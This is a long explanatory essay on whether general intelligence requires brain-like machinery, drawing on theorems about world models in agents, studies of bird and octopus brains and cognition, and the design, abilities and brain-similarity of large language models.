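Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes do not need this knowledge. An agent that is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next step has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If two levers open the gate equally often, either choice is perfect whether they work 10% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved in Theorem 2 that nobody can deduce anything about the size of a transition probability from such an agent's choices. With a longer goal, an agent may have to choose between different numbers of successes with the *same* lever, and the right choice then depends on how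 likely that lever is to work.

### How accurate the model must be

Let *P* be the true probability of some transition. Theorem 1 states that the observer's estimate is never further from *P* than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Some values show how the bound behaves.

| *P* | Failure rate *δ* | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10,001 | 0.007 |
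| 0.5 | 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 10,001 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 101 | 0.004 |

Making the goals a hundred times deeper cuts the error to a tenth. (When *δ* is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster.) The agent in the fourth row may succeed only one hundredth as often as the best possible agent. If it meets that standard on goals with 10,001 sub-goals, its choices reveal as much as those of a perfect agent on goals with 101. In the last row, the error of 0.004 is about four times the probability being estimated, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent knows whether a rare event happens once in a thousand times or never. A capable agent's model can therefore cover the common transitions and omit many of the rare ones.

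Depth 101 is demanding because the agent has to judge the combined result of 50 pulls. A goal that listed each acceptable sequence of results would contain 2^50 of them, about a million billion. But for each transition, the proof only requires the agent to be good at about *n* well-chosen goals, rather than every goal of that depth.

The theorem also covers only part of general intelligence, which involves many environments as well as many goals. Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, which requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose that two lamps always come on together because one triggers the other. An agent can pursue every goal in that room without knowing which lamp is the trigger, but if somebody removes one of the lamps, it will need to know.

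Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. The real world is far larger than any agent, so this would rule out an agent that is reliable at every long-term goal. An agent could still be reliable in the areas it has learned about.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from records of random movement 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. The observer program then gave them goals with depths from 10 to 600 and had access only to their choices.

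For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because using deeper goals could not recover what the agents had never learned.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions and means that the bound guarantees nothing. The average error still fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests that the method can work with agents that do well on average but sometimes fail completely, as most real agents do.

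However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each built an explicit model from its training data and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. Using model-free agents would test Brooks's claim better. The 20-state world is also much simpler than the environments people cope with.

### Chance and hidden states

Real agents often act at random and rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

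For agents that choose at random, the extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the observer can still recover the probabilities, but less precisely than from a deterministic agent. For *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of zero and 50 pulls of the lever, the error bound rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

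Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as one success or a run of *s* failures. If a lever works 10% of the time, the chance of 21 failures in a row is 10.9%, and of 22 is 9.8%. A perfect agent prefers the run of failures when *s* is 21 and the single success when *s* is 22. The observer can tell from this switch alone that the lever works between about 10.0% and 10.3% of the time. The error bound also shrinks faster than the original bound as goals get deeper.

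The result for partly hidden environments is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the lever as often as it needs to, even if it cannot recognise the lever. Only the first move requires skill, because the agent has to judge which alternative is more likely.

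Cifuentes points out two features of this set-up that make the result weaker than it sounds. First, the goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not need to know the transition probabilities at all. Second, slow success counts as much as fast success. If it counted for less, wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy and the theorem might fail. Animals and robots have limited time and can judge their success only by what they observe, so it is still unclear how much of a hidden world they need to model.

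### Whether the agent uses the model

The theorem applies to any architecture, so it is a result about the information an agent has. It supports the view that an agent with many long-term goals must know the likely effects of its actions, which is part of the second step in the argument for brain-like machinery. It does not show how the agent must store that knowledge, because the observer would recover the probabilities in the same way from a cortex, the weights of a neural network or a printed table.

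The agent need not even store them as probabilities. Alice, who memorised her routes around town, could in principle memorise the best route between every pair of addresses. A cartographer could then draw a good map by questioning her, even if she had never seen a map or pictured the town from above. Similarly, an agent could be a huge list of the right actions for every goal and situation. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

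The list is implausible because it would be too long. A world with only five states and two actions has more than 2^60 goals of depth three that offer two alternatives, using Cifuentes's way of counting. The transition probabilities of that world fit in a table of 50 numbers. An agent that handles most of those goals and fits in a real machine must be exploiting what the goals have in common, and the most obvious way is to store something like the table and calculate from it. This is a reason to expect agents to use their models, but it doesn't prove that they do, because an agent that faced only the few goals in the theorem's proof could manage with a short list.

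Another theorem shows that saying something "has" a model can mean very little. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable range of conditions, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as the agent acts and senses. But the interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can credit it only with one permanent belief, that the door is in some condition in which the doorstop can hold it. The interpretation is more informative for a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, because it captures something real about how the detective solves the case.

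Virgo and colleagues regard the model as partly the observer's, because the observer chooses how to interpret the system. The observer has less freedom in the DeepMind theorem, because Richens and colleagues start without the transition probabilities and obtain them from the agent's choices, whereas Virgo and colleagues construct the beliefs using a description of the environment. A doorstop would fail the DeepMind test at the first either-or goal. However, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "world model" ambiguous. Zhu notes that people apply it to simulators, video generators and programs that predict the results of actions, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a world model implicitly.

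To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. They can train a second program to read the state of the environment from the agent's internal activity, change that activity to indicate a different state, and check whether the agent then behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues cite studies of this kind that found signs of world models, and even of planning, in agents with no built-in model. They also warn that it can be hard to tell whether the model is in the agent or in the program that reads it. Their own method avoids that problem because it uses only the agent's choices, but it can underestimate what the agent knows, since an agent with an excellent model and a poor planner would still choose badly.

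## Birds, mammals and octopuses: complex behaviour from different brains

The two theorems leave open what a capable agent has to look like inside, but animals can provide some evidence. Several distantly related groups behave in complicated ways. If they all used the same kind of brain, that would support the argument for brain-like machinery, while different brains would count against at least part of it.

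### Cognition as a response to a complicated world

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith set out the environmental complexity thesis in a 1996 book. In the opening chapter, *Naturalism and teleology*, he writes that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". An animal could do well with one fixed response in a uniform, unchanging world, but when its food, enemies and companions vary, it gains by noticing the differences and acting on them.

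The thesis explains why cognition exists and, as a reviewer for Times Higher Education noted, does not depend on any theory of how the machinery works. Lyon's *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* applies it even to bacteria, which have no neurons. Microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a guide to the complexity of its surroundings, though Lyon warns that it is not always a good guide to the complexity of the bacterium's behaviour. The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a variation on the thesis that separates complex behaviour from complex mechanisms. Simon's imaginary ant, which follows a complicated path using simple rules, shows why the two need separating.

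So the thesis could be true even if similar demands produced very different brains. Apes and crows are a good test because they seem to face similar demands. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) summarises the main theories of primate intelligence, which trace it either to the difficulty of finding food or to the difficulty of social life, including maintaining bonds, cooperating and keeping track of other animals' relationships. Ravens face both kinds of difficulty too.

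### What crows and ravens can do

In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues tested the self-control of ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws. Each bird first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, so the bird could see the food but had to go round to the end instead of pecking straight at it. An earlier comparison of 36 species had linked success in this task to absolute brain size, with great apes at the top. The birds did as well as the apes, although their brains are far smaller.

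The 2020 raven study tested a much wider range of skills, using tests that psychologists had designed for primates and the researchers adapted for birds. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four ages, from four to 16 months, and the researchers compared their scores with those of chimpanzees and orangutans. Even at four months, the ravens performed much like adult apes in tasks about quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. They did worse in tasks about space. The sample was small, and growing up among people may have helped the ravens with tests that people run.

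In a third experiment, Andreas Nieder and colleagues (2020) trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint flash. After a short wait, a coloured signal showed the crow which response meant "yes", so it could not prepare a movement during the wait and had to remember what it had seen. The researchers recorded from single neurons in the NCL (nidopallium caudolaterale), an area at the back of the bird forebrain. Some flashes were so faint that the crow saw them on some trials and missed them on others. During the wait, the activity of many neurons matched the crow's later report better than it matched the flash.

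*The conscious crow*, a commentary on this experiment, discusses it as evidence about consciousness. This section needs only the more modest conclusion that the NCL can hold information until the bird needs it. In mammals, this is typically a function of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the neocortex. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* describes the NCL as its counterpart in function but not in ancestry. This leaves open how similar the two areas are in organisation.

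### Layers, clusters and the number of neurons

Bird and mammal brains clearly differ in their large-scale organisation. The upper part of the forebrain in vertebrates is called the pallium. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers, while in birds most of it consists of clusters of neurons without such layers. Birds also lack the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the neocortex in most mammals. The last common ancestor of the two groups lived about 320 million years ago.

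A bird's brain is small but contains many neurons. Olkowicz and colleagues counted them by breaking brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples. According to *Bird brains*, a commentary on the cylinder experiment, they found about twice as many neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, which include crows and ravens, as in primate brains of similar size. The birds' neurons are smaller and more tightly packed, perhaps because a heavy head would make flying harder.

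Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares the number of pallial neurons with the number in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement.

| Group | Neurons in the pallium for each neuron in the cerebellum |
|---|---|
| Parrots | 1.6 |
| Songbirds | 0.98 |
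| Other birds | 0.7 |
| Mammals | 0.26 |

*Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to invent new behaviours. This correlation could reflect other differences between the species, but it fits the idea that the number of neurons matters more than whether they are arranged in layers.

The parrot study also found that parrots have a greatly enlarged relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum, which gives them a connection like one in primates. Similar demands seem to have produced a similar part. But other birds, including crows and ravens, lack the enlargement, so the behaviour in the three experiments does not depend on it.

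### A cortex-like circuit, and where it came from

The contrast between layers and clusters became less sharp in 2020, when Stacho and colleagues examined the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls. They shone polarised light through thin slices of tissue to see which way the nerve fibres run, and used tracers to follow individual connections. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that fibres in the sensory areas run in columns, that other fibres cross the columns at right angles, and that the same small circuit repeats throughout. This arrangement is similar to that of the neocortex.

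This resemblance in organisation covers only part of the pallium. In birds, the areas that combine information and control movement have a different layout, whereas *Conscious birds* (2025) describes the neocortex as fairly uniform throughout. The NCL is one of the areas without the cortex-like layout, so the crows in Nieder's experiment remembered the flash with neurons in a part of the brain that does not look like cortex even under the new method.

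The repeated circuit has three stages in both groups. An input neuron receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, and passes them to an integrator. The integrator passes them to an output neuron, which sends the result out of the pallium. Harvey Karten noticed the similarity in the 1960s and argued that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. The two groups count as separate cases of the design only if the circuit evolved twice. If Karten was right, they are a single case and provide little evidence about whether evolution would arrive at the design again.

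Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 are relevant here. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) studied how the sensory circuit forms in the embryos of chicks, mice and geckos. At early, middle and late stages, they injected a substance that newly formed cells take up, and later looked at where the marked neurons had settled. Chicks and geckos each have two such circuits, one that develops from the upper (dorsal) part of the embryonic pallium and one from a lower (ventral) part.

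| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Neurons that form first |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, neocortex | dorsal | output |
| Gecko, dorsal cortex | dorsal | output |
| Chick, hyperpallium | dorsal | no fixed order |
| Gecko, dorsal ventricular ridge | ventral | input |
| Chick, dorsal ventricular ridge | ventral | input |

The order in geckos is less certain because the results come from only eight embryos. The mouse and chick also differ in their starting cells. A single mouse stem cell can produce every kind of neuron in the circuit, while the chick's ventral circuit needs stem cells from at least two places.

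The researchers then compared which genes were active in neurons that form early. They pooled the mouse and chick cells and used a program to group them by similarity. Of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which prompt other neurons to fire, four each consisted almost entirely of cells from one species. All four groups of inhibitory neurons, which restrain other neurons, contained cells from both species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits most likely evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a team member, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

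The other two papers agree about the cells. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) found that chickens share most of their inhibitory neuron types with mammals and reptiles, while many of the excitatory types have diverged. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses, and found the same pattern. Both report one striking match among the excitatory neurons, between the mesopallium, a region in the middle of the bird pallium, and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. These findings about mechanism show far more continuity between bird and mammal brains than their layouts would suggest.

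Researchers still dispute whether the circuit evolved once or twice. The argument for two origins assumes that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor keeps developing in the same way. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues support this with the cerebellum, which birds, reptiles and mammals inherited from a common ancestor and which forms in the same order in all of them. They add that nobody has confirmed such a circuit in the pallium of fish or described one in amphibians. But they accept that their method cannot rule out a single origin, because an old circuit could have stayed the same while its development changed. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* makes a similar proposal, that the common ancestor already had the main types of neuron and only their arrangement changed later. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within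 reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes the debate over which parts of the pallium correspond as long-standing and unresolved.

### Octopuses

The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived well over 500 million years ago and probably resembled a small worm. It had at most a very simple brain, so the two groups evolved large brains separately.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons by the usual estimate, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms. Its central brain is a set of lobes that formed from the fused nerve clusters of a mollusc, and the gullet runs through it. The arms can do a good deal without the brain. In 2001 Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord. The arm still extended in almost the same way as a normal one. The details of the movement must therefore come from the arm,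 while in an intact animal the brain presumably controls when it happens. No mammal or bird divides control between brain and limbs to nearly the same extent.

The octopus's unusual body may explain some of this. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, doubt that the environmental complexity thesis is well suited to explaining how animal bodies came to be organised. Eight boneless arms that can bend anywhere are hard to control even in a simple environment, so an octopus's nervous system has to cope with the complexity of its own body as well as that of its surroundings.

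Octopuses rely on the vertical lobe, at the top of the central brain, for learning. When experimenters removed it, the animals had trouble forming new memories. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Sensory signals fan out to some 22 million tiny neurons and then converge on a much smaller layer of output cells. Because the middle layer is so large, each situation can activate its own small set of neurons, which makes it easier to store one memory without disturbing another. About 400,000 inhibitory neurons limit the activity. The connections onto the tiny neurons can strengthen with use and stay strong, a process called long-term potentiation, which also underlies much learning in mammals.

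*Cephalopod Behavior* (2022) describes the changes at the connections as parallel to those in mammals, but the architecture as radically different. However, Bidel and colleagues point out that another part of the mammalian brain, the cerebellum, has the same fan-out and fan-in as the octopus circuit, and so does the mushroom body, the learning centre of an insect's brain. The circuits still differ in detail, because each tiny neuron in the octopus has only one input, while the corresponding cells in the cerebellum and mushroom body typically combine several.

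There is less evidence on problem solving for octopuses than for ravens. In *Pull or Push?*, Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) trained seven octopuses to open an L-shaped container of food. The animals then had to get the container through a tight hole in a clear partition, which took a combination of pulling, releasing and pushing. Once an octopus could do this reliably, the researchers turned the container to a new fixed position, then made the partition opaque, and finally placed the container at random angles. All seven succeeded at every level. They slowed down whenever the task changed, but soon adapted.

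This behaviour is flexible, though it consists of variations on a single task. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* (Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that octopuses more willing to approach new objects were more likely to open a puzzle box, but did not open it sooner than the others. Some failures may therefore reflect caution rather than a lack of ability. Common octopuses live mostly alone, so the demands of social life probably did not produce their abilities.

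### What follows from the comparison

*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2020) draws the usual conclusion that complex cognition requires neither a primate nor a mammalian brain architecture. This seems right for the abilities that researchers have tested. Ravens, for example, are capable of causal reasoning and self-control without a six-layered neocortex.

However, this conclusion covers only those abilities. Ravens match apes on a set of tests, but no bird or octopus has shown anything like the human range of skills, which includes language, mathematics and the design of machines. Even if all the evidence about ravens is right, human ability could still require something that only the neocortex provides. Other animals give no direct evidence against this, because humans are the only living species to have reached that level.

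These animals also provide almost no test of the claim about mechanism. Ravens, apes and octopuses all think with neurons that communicate across synapses, and at least some of their connections strengthen with use. They inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so none of their lineages had to evolve a substitute. Vertebrates share even more. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cite studies that found matching inhibitory neurons in turtles, lizards, amphibians and even lampreys, which are jawless fish. Comparing these animals can show how much the arrangement of neurons may vary, but researchers have to study something without neurons to learn whether neurons are necessary. Lyon's bacteria are one example, but their behaviour is too simple to settle anything about general intelligence.

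The same evidence could also support the opposite view, that few arrangements work, if evolution started from different places and kept arriving at similar ones. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues summarise this idea as "functionality limits diversity". The three-station circuit may have evolved twice, and the fan-out and fan-in pattern appears in insects, octopuses and the mammalian cerebellum. Birds and mammals also have similar large-scale wiring, with many specialised modules joined through a few highly connected hubs. *The conscious crow* identifies the NCL as the largest hub in the bird brain.

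Zaremba's team found that many neurons in the chick's hyperpallium and nidopallium (the part of its ventral ridge that receives signals from the senses) end up alike, even though the two regions develop from different parts of the embryo. In the 2024 preprint of the study, the team compared which stretches of DNA were open for use in each region's cells. They found more than 12,000 stretches that differed between cell types, but none that differed between matching cells from the two regions. The test used only one bird, but it suggests that doing a similar job can make neurons similar whatever their origin.

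On this reading, separate origins strengthen the argument for brain-like organisation. A circuit that evolved twice looks more like a good solution than one that evolved once, which could be an accident that later animals were stuck with. So people who cite birds to show that intelligence can take many forms partly weaken their case if they also hold that the bird circuit evolved independently.

Some of the similarities attributed to convergence may instead be inherited from a common ancestor. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the octopus's vertical lobe use similar genes to certain cells in the fly's mushroom body, and notes that some researchers have suggested a common origin for such structures. If they are right, the octopus and the insect cannot be counted as independent cases.

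Several of the shared arrangements are also very general. Any device that takes in information, combines it and acts on it has an input, an integrator and an output. Networks of modules and hubs are common outside brains, for example in airline routes. Finding such features in two brains is therefore weak evidence that intelligence requires them. The fan-out and fan-in is a more specific scheme, used for storing associations, but nobody has shown that it is the only good one.

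The constraints may also come from the neurons. Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, and signals travel along them slowly, so a brain is more efficient when neurons that work together are close to each other. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest limits of this kind when they attribute the similar circuits to the same physical rules and the same need for efficiency. A machine whose connections were faster and used less space and energy would face different limits, and might do well with an arrangement that would not work in an animal. Convergence among animals therefore cannot show whether all intelligence requires such circuits or only intelligence built from neurons. An artificial network that grew to resemble a brain would be better evidence for a narrow set of workable designs, because its parts are so different from neurons.

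Even if few designs work, they might not be hard to find. If evolution reached the same circuit twice from different starting points, then a search without foresight can find it. Existing animals are only a sample of possible minds. Researchers who map the kinds of cognition that have evolved find large gaps, and nobody can tell from the animals alone whether those gaps exist because such minds can't work or because no lineage happened to evolve them.

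## Large language models: broad ability from a design unlike the brain

Large language models run on ordinary chips and contain no cells, so they can test the claim about mechanism in a way that animals could not. They are also relevant to the claim about organisation, because if training alone makes such a model more brain-like, hard tasks may well require a brain's organisation.

### How a transformer works

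Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer receives a text and calculates how likely each token is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which then passes through many layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list holds little more than the token's identity. Each layer adds to it, and the model uses the final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary.

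A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The model scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score, so scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The model then mixes information from those positions according to the weights and adds the result to the current position's list. The second part is a small network that processes each position separately.

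Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). At the position of "Jordan", attention brings in the fact that the previous token was "Michael". The small networks then add what the model has stored about Michael Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, much as a database would. At "of", attention fetches the relevant item from the earlier position, and "basketball" gets a high score.

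The model learns these facts in training, without anyone writing them in. Its weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Each token in the training text adds a penalty of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is one bit if *p* was a half and three bits if it was an eighth. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code.

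Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, notes that relatively few general equations can describe such an architecture, while the learned content may fill trillions of parameters. This is close to Sutton's recommendation of a compact learner that gets its complexity from data.

### Where the design departs from the brain

| | Transformer | Brain |
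|---|---|---|
| Signals | numbers, computed in fixed steps | brief pulses whose timing can matter |
| Flow of activity | one pass through the layers for each token | continuous activity with many loops |
| Connections during use | fixed | change with experience |
| Learning signal | one overall error, from which backpropagation computes a change for every weight | largely local changes at each connection, and researchers dispute whether anything does the job of backpropagation |
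| Language experience | trillions of words | perhaps 100 million words by adolescence |

The first, third and fourth rows concern mechanism. The second concerns both mechanism and organisation, because the loops between brain areas are part of how the brain divides its work. A transformer does have one large loop, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

### How broad its ability is

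ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was about 0.5%. Models are connected to the test by software called a harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text, it scored 99.9%. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

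METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software, and the model still fails half the time at the measured length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a person for two working days.

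In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

Large language models have a good deal of general intelligence without biological neurons, which is strong evidence against the claim that general intelligence needs the brain's mechanism. Companies publish few details of their newest architectures, but the "T" in GPT stands for transformer, and nothing suggests that these models use spikes or living cells. Anyone who thinks neurons are necessary would need to identify an ability that these models lack and that requires neurons.

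Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the same architecture would have learned far less without it. In this sense, the models depend on brains. But people also learn most of what they know from other people, and where a system's knowledge comes from is a separate question from what internal machinery it needs.

### The gaps, and whether missing brain parts explain them

The clearest gap between language models and people is in the amount of data they learn from. A model trained on ten trillion words has seen about 100,000 times as many as a person meets by adolescence. Marcus and Davis expected a system with little built-in knowledge to need far more data than a child, and for language they were right. To test how much of this gap engineers could close, the BabyLM Challenge limited competitors to 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and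 colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. They used a modified transformer that was no more like the brain than the original. Many competitors tried to imitate childhood by presenting easier material first, mostly with little benefit. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple understanding, so they don't show whether a model could learn mathematics or medicine from so little text.

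Children also get a lot of data from sources other than language. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. If he is right, children may not need less data overall than the models do, although they learn language from far fewer words.

Models also stop learning when people start to use them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in their part of the commentary that a conversation leaves a model's long-term connections unchanged. The model can use anything in the current text but loses it when the text is gone. Engineers can train it further, but new training tends to damage what it learned before. Brains are much better at adding memories without losing old ones, and one reason may be that each situation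 can activate its own small set of neurons, as in the octopus's vertical lobe. This gap is therefore plausibly connected to how brains are organised, but its connection to their mechanism is weaker. Rosenbloom notes that cognitive architectures, programs that mostly store knowledge as explicit rules and facts, typically learn a little at a time while running. They have no neurons either, though none of them has the breadth of a language model.

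Physical skill is the hardest gap to interpret. A language model can explain how to tie a shoelace, but it has no hands and very little experience of force or touch. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), a transformer trained on web pages and recordings of a robot at work, controlled a robot arm by producing movements as strings of tokens. Robots are still much less dexterous than humans, but they also have worse bodies, and the internet contains far fewer records of robot movements than sentences. Nobody has shown that a robot with more data and better hands would still fail because it lacked a cerebellum or spiking neurons.

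LeCun thinks the problem is more fundamental than any one of these gaps. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text captures little of the physical world, and that predicting tokens is a poor substitute for predicting the results of actions and planning accordingly. He would train a system largely on video and give it a separate part that predicts consequences in an abstract form.

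Such a system would still be an artificial neural network that learns by backpropagation. LeCun objects to the training data and the division into parts, so his view concerns organisation and doesn't support the claim about mechanism. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that any agent that reliably reaches enough long-term goals must contain a world model somewhere, so he can't assume that a network has none just because it lacks a separate one. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores makes it harder to argue that text-trained models can't cope with unfamiliar environments, though it is weaker evidence about physical ones such as kitchens and building sites.

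### Predicting brain recordings from a network

Even if a transformer starts out unlike a brain, training might organise what it learns in a brain-like way. Neuroscientists test for this by giving the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They use some of the items to fit a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that predicts each brain recording, then check the predictions on the remaining items.

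In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded neurons in monkeys looking at 5,760 images of objects, and compared the recordings with artificial networks that engineers had optimised to recognise objects. The top layer of the best network predicted about half of the variation that wasn't random noise in the recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better, although nobody had fitted them to brain data beforehand.

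*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) summarises later work which found that the order of the layers also matched, with early layers best predicting early visual areas and late layers best predicting late ones. This is useful evidence because a network with many varied units might predict almost any recording reasonably well, but that alone would not put its layers in the right order.

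In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variation in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, but scores on other language tasks showed no such relationship.

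In *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a serious problem with results of this kind. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly divide the scans into fitting and test sets, many test scans will have been taken close to scans used for fitting. With this method, a trivial measure based only on closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. The team then tested on unbroken stretches of data. In the dataset they examined most closely, sentence length and position, together with a fixed list of numbers representing each word, accounted for most of what the trained models had predicted, and only a little of the match depended on how the words combined.

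A high score therefore does not show that a model processes sentences as people do. Soni and colleagues, cited by Yamins and Nayebi, ranked the same models by three common measures of similarity and found correlations of only 0.64 to 0.73 between the measures. So the model that is "most like the brain" on one measure may not be on another. Untrained networks also predict neurons' responses better than chance, so part of the match comes from the architecture before any learning.

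Another weakness of the vision networks as evidence of convergence is that their convolutional design descends from earlier models that drew on the visual cortex. Their designers mostly knew little neuroscience and wanted to win image-recognition contests, but any resemblance to the brain is still partly inherited, like the genes that octopuses and flies may share. Transformers draw less on the brain, so a resemblance in a transformer would be more surprising.

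### Whether networks converge on the same picture of the world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, predicting resemblance even between systems that learn different tasks. They argue that pictures and text are both evidence about the same world, so networks trained on either should come to represent it in similar ways as they improve. If they are right, a brain should resemble these networks too, because it learns from the same world.

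Huh and colleagues used pictures and their captions to test whether vision networks and language models organise the world alike. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision network represents most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model. If the two networks are alike, these two sets of neighbours should overlap. Better language models did overlap more with vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

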